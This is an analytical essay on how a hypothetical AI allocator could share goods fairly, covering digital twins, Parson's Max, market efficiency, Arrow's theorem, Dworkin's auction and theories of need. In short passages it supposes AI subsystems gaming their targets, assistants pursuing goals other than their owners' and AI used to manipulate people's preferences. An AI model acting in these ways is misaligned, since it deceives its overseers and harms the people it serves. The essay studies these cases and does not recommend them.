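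These theorems concern rules that must work whatever people want, and an allocator might do well enough with a rule that meets a weaker standard. For instance, under equal budgets with millions of people, one person's bid hardly changes the token price of the bay, so people gain little by bidding dishonestly. An allocator could also infer what people want from their behaviour instead of asking them, but people who know that their behaviour determines their share can change it, perhaps by looking at pictures of the bay more often.

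### Predicting what people want

An allocator that could predict everyone's choices would not have to ask people what they want. The closest tests so far use "digital twins", in which researchers give a language model information about one person and have it answer questions as that person would.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the largest projects, and some of the results look impressive. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built a digital twin of each. The twins were 86% as accurate at predicting answers they had not seen as people were at reproducing their own answers when asked again. Toubia and colleagues then collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Their twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. This implies that people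 match their earlier answers only about 82% of the time, so even a perfect record of someone's earlier answers would get some of their later ones wrong.

Much of the twins' accuracy, however, comes from general knowledge about people. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given rich personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, and twins given only demographic details scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The personal data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's, but only to a modest level.

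Wang and colleagues used Toubia's twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce the average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some results but did not reliably solve this problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to generic expectations, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

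This matters because production and distribution require different information. Suppose half a town wants salmon tonight and half wants beef. If the allocator's predictions got this split right but were wrong about who wanted which, it could use them to decide how much salmon to catch but not whom to give it to.

None of these studies comes close to showing that an AI system could give each person what they would have chosen, which full assignment needs to be efficient. The studies tested survey answers and laboratory tasks, though, and an allocator with years of meals and ratings to learn from might predict tonight's dinner far better than a twin predicts a survey answer. Assignment with override needs much less than full assignment, because the woman can send back the salmon and the planner can learn from that. But an override does not settle who gets the bay, because people give up nothing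 by asking for it.

### Parson's Max

In Parson's thought experiment, an AI system called Max runs the economy to promote human welfare. Max has unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. Parson lets people choose what they consume. He dislikes having others choose for him, and he worries that giving up such choices may be incompatible with flourishing. People's choices also give Max information about their preferences that it may not be able to get any other way.

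He also assumes that many things remain scarce, partly because people want status. For people to choose freely among scarce things, something has to limit their total consumption. Parson argues that any limit that does not dictate particular choices will look to consumers like prices and a budget, so Max's economy keeps money. Equal budgets would also satisfy this argument, which requires only some kind of budget, not money that people can save or lend.

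Parson considers three versions of Max. Quantity Max tells each firm what supplies it will receive and what it must deliver. Price Max sets all the prices and lets firms respond. Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, lets buyers and sellers settle on a price, then adds a tax or subsidy to reflect the effects on everyone else. If a boat trip costs 40 and causes 15 in damage to a reef, the passenger pays 55. Parson prefers this version because the market supplies most of the information and Max corrects what the market gets wrong.

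He rejects Quantity Max because of incentives, not because the calculations are too hard. Human managers would have information that Max lacked, and could use their discretion to cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their workers. Samothrakis makes a similar point about bread. If a planner orders 100 loaves, the people running the bakery have an incentive to cut corners, and more detailed instructions lead to more sophisticated cheating.

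The hypothetical allocator has no human managers, which removes the original basis of the objection. But Parson also considers firms run by AI systems separate from Max. These systems might try to enrich their own firms or define welfare differently from Max, so the bargaining would continue between machines. If the allocator ran every bakery itself, that conflict would also disappear, unless the system was engineered in a way that let parts of it learn to meet their targets as a dishonest manager does.

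The consumers would still be human, though. They know things about their own wants that the allocator does not, and 60 of them want one of the 20 places at the bay. Full automation could therefore solve the incentive problem in production without solving it in distribution.

### The case for keeping markets

Goldstein and Salib defend markets under democratic government even for a far future with very advanced AI. They imagine a superintelligent planner that has solved the information problem and wants only to maximise welfare, in a world with no innovations left to make. They argue that even this planner could not improve on the market's outcome. The first welfare theorem implies that this outcome is already efficient, and the second implies that a society can use transfers to get whatever distribution of wealth it likes. At best the planner would reach the same outcome at a lower cost,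 and they expect AI to make market transactions very cheap too.

This argument shows less than it appears to, because if a perfect planner and a perfect market can reach the same allocation, efficiency is no reason to prefer either. Real markets also suffer from monopoly and externalities, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, and their case relies on liberal governments correcting these with measures such as taxes and breaking up large firms. They argue more persuasively that we cannot base policy on the assumption of a perfect AI planner. The hypothetical assumes a competent allocator, but the results on misreporting and prediction indicate how competent it would have to be.

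Part of their case becomes stronger when nobody needs to work. The transfers in the second theorem are lump sums, which people receive or pay whatever they do. Real governments mostly tax earnings, which can discourage people from working. If robots did all the necessary work, a government could give everyone an equal weekly budget without that worry, so a market with a fair starting point would be easier to arrange than it is now.

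Goldstein and Salib also doubt that abundance would make prices pointless. A person's wants might approach a limit without ever reaching it, so she would still prefer a little more of one thing to a little more of another. And if the population keeps growing, the average person may not have vastly more than people have today.

The point about limits is correct, but it does little to show that markets would matter. Suppose that someone's satisfaction from n meals is n/(n + 1). Her hundredth meal raises it from 0.9900 to about 0.9901. She is not sated, so the first theorem still applies, but she would lose almost nothing if an allocator wasted that meal. For plentiful things, the market may keep its advantage, but the advantage may be too small to be worth having. It would matter much more for the bay, the house beside it and other people's evenings. The point about population is a reason to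 doubt that there would be plenty at all, which the hypothetical takes for granted.

### Autonomy as a condition of efficiency

The classical first theorem treats people's preferences as fixed and assumes that the person who benefits from a purchase is the one who chose it. AI systems that shop for people, or shape what they want, put both assumptions in doubt. Perrier responds by making a person's welfare depend on three things, written W(x, r, s). The x stands for her goods, r for her rights to make her own decisions, and s for the institutions that govern matters such as delegation and manipulation. In the autonomy-qualified version of the theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient in terms of this richer kind of welfare if seven conditions hold:

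1. Society has settled, before trading begins, whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
2. Every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, a fixed assignment or institutional protection.
3. An AI system that chooses for a person either shares her objective or faces a cost that brings its choices into line with hers.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation.
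5. Prices reflect the origin and quality of what people exchange, and who is liable if it goes wrong.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best bundle they can afford.
7. Welfare varies continuously, and everyone would always like a little more of something that has a price.

The proof is the classical one, with rights added to the bundles. Perrier concentrates on what happens when condition 3 or condition 4 fails.

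Condition 3 fails when an AI assistant pursues something other than its owner's welfare. Perrier proves that if we can measure the assistant's goal and the owner's welfare on the same scale, the owner loses at most twice the assistant's largest error. Suppose salmon is worth 10 to the woman and beef 5, and her assistant can misjudge a dinner by up to 3 points. It might score the salmon at 7 and the beef at 8, and buy the beef. She loses 5 points, and the most she could lose with errors of that size is 6. The result is reassuring if the assistant makes small mistakes, but not if it has misunderstood what she cares about.

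Condition 4 fails when someone changes what people want and no price or rule accounts for it. Perrier calls this an autonomy externality. Suppose a firm has spare pools and uses an AI system to make its customers prefer them to the bay. Holidays sell at low prices and supply equals demand, but the price of a pool holiday leaves out the customers' loss of control over their own wants. Perrier proposes the remedies economists already use for smoke, such as taxes, liability and regulation. This improves on a standard that only counts satisfied preferences, because it gives us a reason to object when the allocator persuades 40 people to prefer pools.

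In both cases we lose the guarantee of efficiency, although the outcome might be efficient anyway. We also lose it when an allocator abolishes prices, because the proof starts from a competitive equilibrium and adds up what people's bundles cost. An allocator under full assignment might still arrive at an efficient allocation, but we would need another way to check. The guarantee could hold under equal budgets, because people pay for things with tokens, provided that they want more than their tokens will buy.

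Perrier's definition of efficiency also compares only allocations under the same institutions. A market could be efficient by this definition even if everyone would be better off under an allocator, and the reverse is possible too, so we cannot use the theorem to choose between them. The companion paper raises a
problem for Goldstein and Salib, which is that rights to run one's own life need not behave like goods with a price. If autonomy counts as part of welfare, prices and transfers may therefore be unable to bring about the best allocation.

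### What efficiency leaves undecided

Suppose two people are dividing 100 loaves of bread, and each always wants more. Giving all 100 to one person is efficient, because the other could gain only at her expense. Giving them 50 each is also efficient, and so is any other division that hands out all the bread. Giving them 49 each and wasting two loaves is inefficient, although most of us would prefer it to giving one person everything. An allocator that aimed only at efficiency would have no reason to choose 50 each over all 100 to one person.

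The classical standard also doesn't take into account who chooses. If the woman gets the dinner she likes best, the result is equally efficient whether she or the planner ordered it. Efficiency can even conflict with letting people decide purely personal matters for themselves, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970.

Goldstein and Salib leave the choice among efficient allocations to democratic governments, which can redistribute wealth before people trade. One proposal is to give everyone the same income and let them buy what they like. But some people need much more than others, so equal incomes might not give everyone an equitable share.

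## What an equitable share is

An allocator instructed to share equitably would need a rule for comparing whole allocations. Suppose it can run the economy in three ways, which would give Ann and Ben these levels of well-being:

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4.58 | 2 |
| Plan B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4.65 | 4 |
| Plan C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 5 |

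A social welfare function is a rule that ranks allocations based on the well-being of everyone in them. Plan A ranks first if the rule adds up each person's well-being, plan B if it adds up the square roots, and plan C under maximin, which counts only the well-being of the worst-off person. All three rules are impartial, in that swapping Ann's and Ben's names would change nothing, and all three have defenders who think they are fair.

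### The reasons behind the rules

Utilitarians add up well-being because they think a benefit matters equally whoever receives it. Moving from plan B to plan A gives Ann 3 and takes 2 from Ben, so a planner who refused would be giving Ben's interests extra weight. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) quotes the economist John Harsanyi's claim that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people's equally urgent needs. Sen replies that utilitarianism counts only what each person would gain from a little more, not how much they already have. If everyone were alike, it would happen to produce equal shares of a fixed stock of goods.

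Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Adding up square roots is one way to express this, since raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total and raising someone from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) distinguishes this view from the belief that inequality is bad in itself. On that belief, cutting Ann from 10 to 2 under plan A would make things better in one respect, although it would help nobody. Parfit calls this the levelling down objection. It doesn't affect prioritarians, who see only a loss to Ann.

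The case for maximin comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. He thought they would protect the worst position and accept inequalities only if these improved it. Rawls applied this rule to goods such as income rather than to well-being, and gave basic liberties priority over it. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

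Sen objects that leximin ignores how much people gain or lose. It prefers welfare levels of (3, 2) to (10, 1) for the same reason it prefers (3, 2) to (4, 1). It also ignores how many people lose, so it would let a billion people suffer to help one who is worse off. Sen proved that, under two standard conditions, anyone who gives priority to the worse-off person, even if only when exactly one other person is affected, must accept leximin in full. An allocator that followed leximin for billions of people would have to organise much of the economy around the unhappiest person alive, even if it could do very little for him.

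### Arrow's theorem

All these rules compare Ann's well-being with Ben's. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, and in 1951 he asked how a society could choose using only each person's ranking of the options.

Majority voting doesn't always settle a choice. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are deciding what to put on a headland. Ann's order of preference is garden, pool, theatre. Ben's is pool, theatre, garden, and Cal's is theatre, garden, pool. The garden beats the pool by two votes to one, the pool beats the theatre, and the theatre beats the garden. Whatever they build, a majority would prefer something else.

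Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
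3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences society follows in every case.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow's theorem states that, for a finite number of people and more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

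Arrow included the first condition because he assumed that a society chooses its rule before it knows what people prefer. The condition would still apply to an allocator that knew everyone's current rankings, because tastes change and it would need a way to handle the new rankings. Its defenders could say that its later choices need not match its earlier ones in the way independence requires, but that amounts to dropping the fifth condition instead of the first.

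### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

A more common way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to reject his view that we cannot compare people's well-being. Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another is not enough unless we also know how Ann's preferences compare with Ben's. With that information, both maximin and the utilitarian sum satisfy the remaining conditions.

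The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the different comparisons the rules require. Maximin requires us to know who is worse off, while the utilitarian sum requires a common unit for comparing Ann's gain with Ben's loss. If we had measured Ben on a scale three times as fine, his scores would be 6, 12 and 15 instead of 2, 4 and 5. The sum would then favour plan C, and maximin would favour plan B. Unless there is a fact about how Ann's scale corresponds to Ben's, the choice of plan depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

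The square-root rule also needs a true zero. If we add 10 to every score in the table, the sum and maximin still pick the same plans, but the square-root rule switches from plan B to plan A. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, without a true zero, the only rules that meet a few further conditions are leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum except perhaps in ties. An allocator taking a middle course between these would therefore have to know at what point a life contains no well-being.

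How an AI could compare people's well-being depends on what well-being is. Welfare economists found that pleasures are hard to compare. If well-being is getting what you want, an allocator could score everyone's favourite outcome as 1 and their least favourite as 0. But then a man who enjoys only caviar might score no higher with caviar than a woman with modest tastes does with a cheap meal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that it is fair to treat the two as equally well off. Comparisons are easier if well-being consists of things an outsider can check, such as being well fed and able to move around.

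The ratings in Pałka's planned day would not let the planner compare one person's enjoyment with another's. If the woman gives salmon 9 and beef 6, the planner learns which she prefers, but not whether she enjoys salmon more than a neighbour who never gives anything above 7. Asking for grades such as "good" and "poor" can avoid Arrow's result, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a closely related result holds if people have different thresholds for awarding them. People would also have a reason to exaggerate, as with the places at the bay, and under maximin the best way to get more would be to report that you were miserable.

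### Equality of welfare, resources or capabilities

People who agree on equality still disagree about what to equalise. Two cases, one about disability and one about expensive tastes, help test the answers.

Suppose the allocator has 100 units of goods to divide between Ann and Dee. Ann's well-being is the square root of her share. Dee has a disability, and gets half as much well-being as Ann would from the same share. The rules give these results:

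| Rule | Ann's goods | Dee's goods |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of well-being | 80 | 20 |
| Largest sum of square roots of well-being | 61 | 39 |
| Equal goods | 50 | 50 |
| Equal well-being | 20 | 80 |

Sen used a similar case against utilitarianism. Dee gets less out of each unit, so utilitarianism gives her fewer units, which leaves her even worse off. In this example the square-root rule also gives her less than half, so a moderate priority for the worse off doesn't guarantee extra help for disabled people. The result depends on assuming that extra goods do less for Dee. If the first thing she bought was a wheelchair that transformed her life, utilitarianism might give her the larger share.

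Equality of welfare, meaning equal well-being, helps Dee most here, but it favours people with expensive tastes. Sen describes people who need champagne and caviar to reach the well-being that others get from a sandwich and beer. Equalising well-being would give them far more resources than everyone else. The standard also fails Dee if she is cheerful. Someone with a sunny temperament or a strong religious faith may be as happy as her neighbours even though she cannot leave her house, and a rule based only on happiness would provide no reason to give her a wheelchair. Rawls also objected that any rule based only on satisfaction counts the pleasure that some people take in others having less freedom.

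Equality of resources avoids the champagne problem because it gives everyone the same means and leaves them responsible for what they want. Rawls's list of means includes rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. On this standard, Dee's disability gives her no claim to more. Sen calls the standard a kind of fetishism because it values goods themselves instead of what they do for people. He adds that the problem is widespread, since people's needs also vary with climate, working conditions and body size.

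The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to repair equality of resources in a two-part 1981 article. He proposed asking how much insurance people would buy against disability if they had equal wealth and faced the same risk. For example, if one person in 20 will become disabled, insurance that pays 40 tokens costs each person 2. If the average person would buy it, everyone pays 2 tokens and Dee receives 40. This also limits what society owes her, because few people would pay a premium so high that it left them little to live on.

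Dworkin didn't extend the insurance to people who love plovers' eggs and are glad they do, but he allowed that a craving someone wishes he could lose might count as a handicap. This distinction is harder to maintain if an allocator shapes people's tastes. If it had taught someone to love the bay, it could hardly tell him that satisfying that taste was his own responsibility.

Sen proposes instead to equalise basic capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. His examples are moving about, meeting nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. On this view, Dee has a claim to a wheelchair whatever her mood, while the man who wants champagne has no special claim, because he can be well nourished without it. Capabilities also differ from results. In one of Sen's later examples, a person who fasts eats as little as a person who starves,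 but could have eaten. An allocator that fed everyone well but never let them refuse a meal would keep them nourished while denying them the capability to do otherwise.

Nussbaum made the approach more specific by listing ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others, play, control over one's environment, and practical reason (being able to form and reflect on a plan for one's own life). She argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, so better health cannot make up for a lack of control over one's environment.

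The main difficulty is weighing capabilities against one another. If the allocator has only one human teacher to assign, it must decide whether helping a deaf child to communicate matters more than helping a blind child to get around. Sen admits that the weights depend partly on a society's conventions, and he offers basic capabilities as only a partial guide. Judging shares by basic capabilities still works better in both test cases than judging them by welfare or by counting goods, and an allocator could check many of these capabilities without knowing how happy anyone is.

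### The envy test and Dworkin's auction

Once people can meet their basic needs, there may still be goods to share out among people who want different things. Envy-freeness is a test of whether the allocation is fair. An allocation is envy-free if no one prefers someone else's bundle of goods to their own, whether or not anyone feels envy.

Suppose there are 12 apples and 12 books. Ann values each apple at 3 and each book at 1, while Ben values each apple at 1 and each book at 3. If each gets 6 apples and 6 books, each values their share at 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 24. Neither envies the other, because their shares are the same, but a different split would be worth more to both.

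Now suppose each of them gets 12 tokens to spend as they like, and each apple or book costs one token. Ann buys all the apples and Ben buys all the books. Each values their own bundle at 12 × 3 = 36 and the other's at only 12, so there is still no envy.

Dworkin tells a larger version of this story about shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island. Each gets the same number of clamshells, and an auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain why he thought equality required a market. In his view, the value of a person's share should reflect how much others give up by going without it. The price measures this, so a taste for plovers' eggs is expensive only if other people want the eggs too.

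The auction doesn't require anyone to compare Ann's happiness with Ben's, because each of them judges both bundles by their own tastes. It therefore offers another way to avoid the conclusion of Arrow's theorem. To test an allocation for envy, we need to know how Ben ranks it against the allocation in which he and Ann swap bundles. Under the independence condition, we can't use that information. The economist Marc Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition that allows rules to use it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

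But an allocation without envy can still be unequal. Suppose the allocator gives Ann all 12 apples and 4 of the books. Her bundle is worth 40 to her. Ben's 8 books are worth 24 to him, and he would value her bundle at 12 + 12 = 24, so he has no reason to envy her. The allocation is also Pareto efficient. Equal budgets lead instead to the even result of 36 each. They seem fair because both people start with the same purchasing power, a principle that does not follow from the envy test.

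The auction also leaves out differences between the buyers themselves, which is why Dworkin needed the insurance scheme. According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), he wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", so that they reflected people's choices but not their natural advantages. In an ordinary economy the two are hard to separate, because a high income may come from effort or talent. Much of this difficulty disappears when nobody lives on wages. Giving everyone an equal budget would in effect repeat Dworkin's auction every week, and because unspent tokens lapse, small advantages could not grow into large ones. Disability and illness would still need separate treatment.

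A fair auction also doesn't require private ownership of the robots that make the goods. Jarrett, in *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property*, argues that common ownership suits Dworkin's principle better, and suggests participatory planning for production. An allocator that knew Ann's and Ben's tastes could give Ann the apples and Ben the books without an auction. This would be easy with two goods, but the evidence on predicting individual preferences gives little reason to expect the same success with thousands.

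### What abundance changes

Most of these disputes matter less when things are plentiful. If robots can make champagne at almost no cost, a taste for it is no longer expensive, and giving Dee the best wheelchair available takes nothing from Ann. Only tastes for scarce things, such as the bay, remain expensive.

Abundance also weakens the case for priority. Adding 10 to every score in the first table only changed the scale, but suppose abundance really made Ann and Ben 10 points better off under every plan. The square-root rule would then choose plan A, like the utilitarian sum, because Ben's position would no longer be bad enough to outweigh Ann's larger gain. Maximin would still choose plan C, and people who object to the gap itself might too. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* observes that priority for the worse off cannot explain why some egalitarians feel guilt or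 shame at being better off than others, and people could feel this even if nobody was badly off.

Suppose 52 households want the only house by the sea. Demolishing it would make them equal, so someone who valued only equality would have to approve. More sensible options include taking turns, holding a lottery and charging a price.

Whether turns are better than a lottery depends on what people want the house for. Suppose each household's well-being is 100 without it. A whole year there would add 100, because the family would settle in and make friends, but a week would add only 1. Taking turns gives each household 1. A lottery for the whole year gives one household 100 and the others nothing, an expected gain of about 1.9 each. Every household would prefer the lottery beforehand, although 51 of them will lose. The utilitarian sum favours the lottery, as does the square-root rule by a small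 margin (524.1 to 522.6). Maximin favours turns if we apply it to the results, because turns leave the worst-off household at 101 instead of 100, but it favours the lottery if we apply it to people's prospects before the draw. An allocator told to protect the worst off would therefore also need to be told whether to compare results or prospects.

If the house is mainly a holiday home, a week might add 3, because much of the pleasure comes from the change. Taking turns would then give every household more than it could expect from the lottery, and would be the best choice under all three rules. The allocator could also combine the methods by drawing lots for the order and giving each household a full year. Every household would have had its year after 52 years, but with 1,000 households most people would die before their turn came.

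A price lets the people who want a house most have it in return for giving up something else. Housemates use prices this way when they pay different rents for unequal rooms. Science News' *A fair deal for housemates* describes a procedure by the mathematician Francis Su in which housemates repeatedly say which room they would choose at various rents, until they find rents that everyone can accept. Sometimes the others pay someone to take the worst room.

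The same method could work for the house. Suppose only Ann and Ben want it for the week, and it is worth 60 tokens to her and 40 to him. If Ann gets the house and the allocator moves 25 tokens from her budget to his, she is 35 tokens ahead and would be only 25 ahead in Ben's place. Ben is 25 ahead and would be only 15 ahead in hers, so neither envies the other. But this works only because the tokens buy other scarce things that Ben wants, such as concerts. If the house were the only scarce thing left, extra tokens would be worth nothing to him, and the allocator would have to rely on turns or chance.

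Neither a lottery nor a price takes account of why people want the house. Ann might want it for the view, and Ben because his child breathes more easily by the sea. Many people would think Ben's family should have it, even if Ann would give up more tokens.

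## Meeting needs and satisfying preferences

Ben's child needs the sea air, while Ann only wants the view. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. Needs and preferences don't always match. A toddler needs vegetables but refuses them, while his father wants a third slice of cake he doesn't need. An allocator that cannot satisfy every need and preference has to decide which to put first.

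### What counts as a need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of an arsonist who needs a match. He needs it only for his own purpose, so nobody has any reason to give him one. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that all needs depend on some purpose in this way. If Mary needs a hat, we can ask what for, and on Barry's view only the answer matters morally. David Wiggins replied that the word "need" sometimes already includes the purpose. When we say a baby needs a clean nappy, we mean that the baby will come to harm without it, so nobody asks what the baby needs it for.

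Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, sets out Wiggins's account more exactly. Roughly, a person needs something if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm, and there is at least one such future. Which futures are realistic depends partly on technology, so someone with failing kidneys needs dialysis today, but nobody needed it in 1900. Colton objects that the account leaves out precautions. A driver without a seatbelt will probably arrive unhurt, so in some realistic futures he escapes harm without one, yet we would still say he needs one. Colton therefore also counts things that reduce danger as needs. An allocator would have to do the same to treat vaccines and smoke alarms as needs.

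Wiggins gives moral weight to vital needs. A need is vital when going without the thing would do grave harm, the person could not adapt to its absence, and hardly anything else could replace it. Harry Frankfurt looks at whether the person could give up the desire behind the need. A man who takes up photography may need a better camera, but he could take up something else. An addict needs his drug because he cannot stop craving it, and a sick woman needs medicine whatever she happens to want. Frankfurt argues that only the addict and the sick woman are harmed by going without, so only their needs have special moral force. Awkwardly, this implies that an allocator able to shape desires could turn someone's preference for hotel pools into a need by giving him a craving he could never lose.

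David Braybrooke counts something as a basic need if people could not carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. His list includes food, rest, companionship, education, recreation and freedom from harassment. If an AI made work unnecessary, the role of worker would become optional, but most of the items on the list would still be basic needs, because parents and citizens need them too.

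Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue that people need physical health and autonomy to take part, without impairment, in any form of life. They use social science to identify what these two basic needs require in practice, such as clean water, protective housing, a secure childhood and close relationships, and they suggest ways to measure each. Of these accounts, theirs would be the easiest to turn into instructions for an allocator.

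### How needs are supposed to differ from wants

Defenders of the idea say that needs are objective, that they can be fully met, and that nothing else makes up for an unmet need. All three claims hold for the clearest cases, such as a thirsty person's need for water, but each is weaker when the case is less clear.

Needs are objective in that a blood test can show that someone lacks iron, whatever she says. This would spare an allocator some of the trouble it has with reported preferences, since anaemia is harder to fake than a preference. Critics answer that people disagree widely about what they need. A Bedouin may say that he needs camels, and a young New Yorker that she needs the internet. The usual reply is to distinguish needs from their satisfiers, the particular things that meet them. Everyone needs recreation, for example, but one person gets it from music and another only from walking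 in the mountains. This reply makes needs look more universal, but it also means that an allocator must know people's tastes to work out what will meet their needs.

It also leaves open how badly off someone must be before we say they need more. The political theorist David Miller sets the threshold at a minimally decent life by the standards of the person's own society, so literacy is a need in a technologically advanced society but not in every society. Colton thinks we ordinarily set the threshold higher. If a friend tells us her life is "minimally decent", we do not say we are glad things are going well, and we may ask what she needs. A doctor can tell an allocator whether someone falls below a given threshold, but not where the threshold should be. On Miller's view, the threshold would also rise with the general standard of living. If everyone else spent a month at the sea each year,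 a person who never went might one day count as being in need.

Some needs can be met in full. A woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets them has no further claim to food, whereas a music lover can always want another concert. Medicine is different, because each new treatment that prolongs life gives people something else to need. Robots could make dialysis machines plentiful without ending this process. Other needs on Braybrooke's list, such as companionship, social acceptance and sexual activity, depend on other people's willingness, which machines cannot produce. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that we have a general duty to associate with isolated people when nobody else is responsible for them, but few people would accept a similar duty concerning sex. An allocator could therefore introduce lonely people to each other, but it could not guarantee to meet all their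 needs.

It is more plausible to give needs a large but limited weight, which falls as the harm becomes less serious, than to give them absolute priority over wants. The claim that nothing else makes up for an unmet need is convincing when the shortage is severe. No number of concerts compensates someone for having no water. But if health always took priority over wants, the allocator would have to close every theatre if that freed enough resources to lengthen the average life by one minute. People don't treat their own health this way. They climb mountains and stay up late, accepting small risks for things they enjoy.

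### The diet and the monument

The best-known argument for putting needs first comes from Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*. He imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The argument runs as follows:

1. The man wants the monument more than he wants a decent diet.
2. If the strength of his claims on other people depended on the strength of his preferences, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as his claim to food.
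3. It is not. Others have a stronger reason to see that he can eat than to help him build.
4. So the strength of a claim depends on something other than preference.

Almost everyone accepts step 3 on first hearing it, but the argument gives no independent reason to believe it. Scanlon admits that the reasons for judging claims by an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, we said that we must relieve hunger because it is urgent, but by "urgent" meant only that we must relieve it.

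One way to avoid the circle is to ask what people would agree to. Metapsychology's *The Philosophy of Need*, a book review, describes an argument by Gillian Brock based on a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. She thinks people choosing fairly would want to meet everyone's basic needs before sharing out any surplus, and she cites research in which most people preferred arrangements that protect everyone from serious harm and guarantee some basic liberties. This shows that putting needs first is popular, which matters if a society has to agree on instructions for an allocator. It is weaker evidence that putting needs first is correct, because people might choose it only out of fear of being the unlucky one.

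### To each according to his needs

Karl Marx wrote in 1875 that a fully developed communist society would distribute goods "to each according to his needs", but only once production had grown enough to overcome scarcity. The hypothetical allocator meets this condition for most goods, and for those the principle simply requires giving everyone whatever they need. Its requirements are much less clear for goods that remain scarce, such as hours with a human nurse.

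The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with food. Suppose that Ann is 1,000 kilocalories short of a healthy day's diet, Ben is 500 short, and the allocator has only 600 to give. It could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann is still short by | Ben is still short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give in proportion to each shortage | 400 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
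| Leave both equally short | 550 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Count each kilocalorie for Ann as worth two for Ben, because she started twice as short | 600 | 0 | 400 | 500 |

Dividing the food in proportion leaves Ann much hungrier than Ben, although it sounds fair. Leaving both equally short avoids this but, like leximin, could devote everything to people it barely helps. Weighting needs by the size of the shortage is more flexible, but enough people with minor headaches could then outweigh one person who needs a kidney transplant. Roger Crisp, who defends such weights, avoids this by excluding trivial needs until the serious ones have been met, and admits that everything then depends on where the line between them is drawn. Another rule is to minimise the total shortage. All three divisions leave 900 kilocalories of need unmet, so this rule cannot choose between them, and it would favour Ben over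 Ann if his body used food more efficiently.

Distribution by need rather than by preference can therefore take several forms, and someone still has to choose among them, much as they would have to choose a social welfare function.

### The library and the gym

Preference theorists can answer the monument case with James Griffin's example of a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment that would improve their health. Exercise is a need and the extension is not, but after careful thought the scholars prefer the extension. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that we ought to give them the equipment when they value it less and the well-being at stake is their own.

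A preference theorist can also explain why needs usually come first. Hungry people nearly always want food more than anything else, so an allocator that gave priority to strong preferences would feed them before it built monuments. On this view, needs are evidence of what people want most, and we should disregard them when we have better evidence.

Scanlon's monument case concerns how much other people owe someone, while Griffin's library case concerns which of two benefits a group should receive. The two cases seem to support opposite conclusions, but one can consistently hold that need determines the size of a person's share and preference determines its contents. The man who wants a monument could then receive the cost of a decent diet and spend it on stone, but wanting a taller monument would not entitle him to more.

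This compromise has a weakness. Suppose a decent diet costs 30 tokens a week, and the man spends all 30 on stone. By Friday he is starving. If the allocator feeds him, he has received 60 tokens' worth of help and others may copy him, but if it refuses, he may die. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. *Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) cites Bruce and Waldman's argument that the dilemma can make aid in kind more efficient than cash, even when the giver knows everything about the recipient. A guaranteed floor largely avoids the dilemma, because he gets dinner on Friday however he has used the rest of his share.

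Aid in kind can also help a giver who doesn't know who is in need. If a planner offers tokens to everyone, everyone will take them, but people with something better to eat may turn down plain dinners. The food then goes to those who need it, and the planner doesn't have to check what anyone has at home.

### Autonomy as a need

Doyal and Gough claim that autonomy is a basic need, which suggests that we have drawn the contrast between needs and choice too sharply. If they are right, an allocator that fed and housed people but destroyed their ability to decide anything would leave a basic need unmet.

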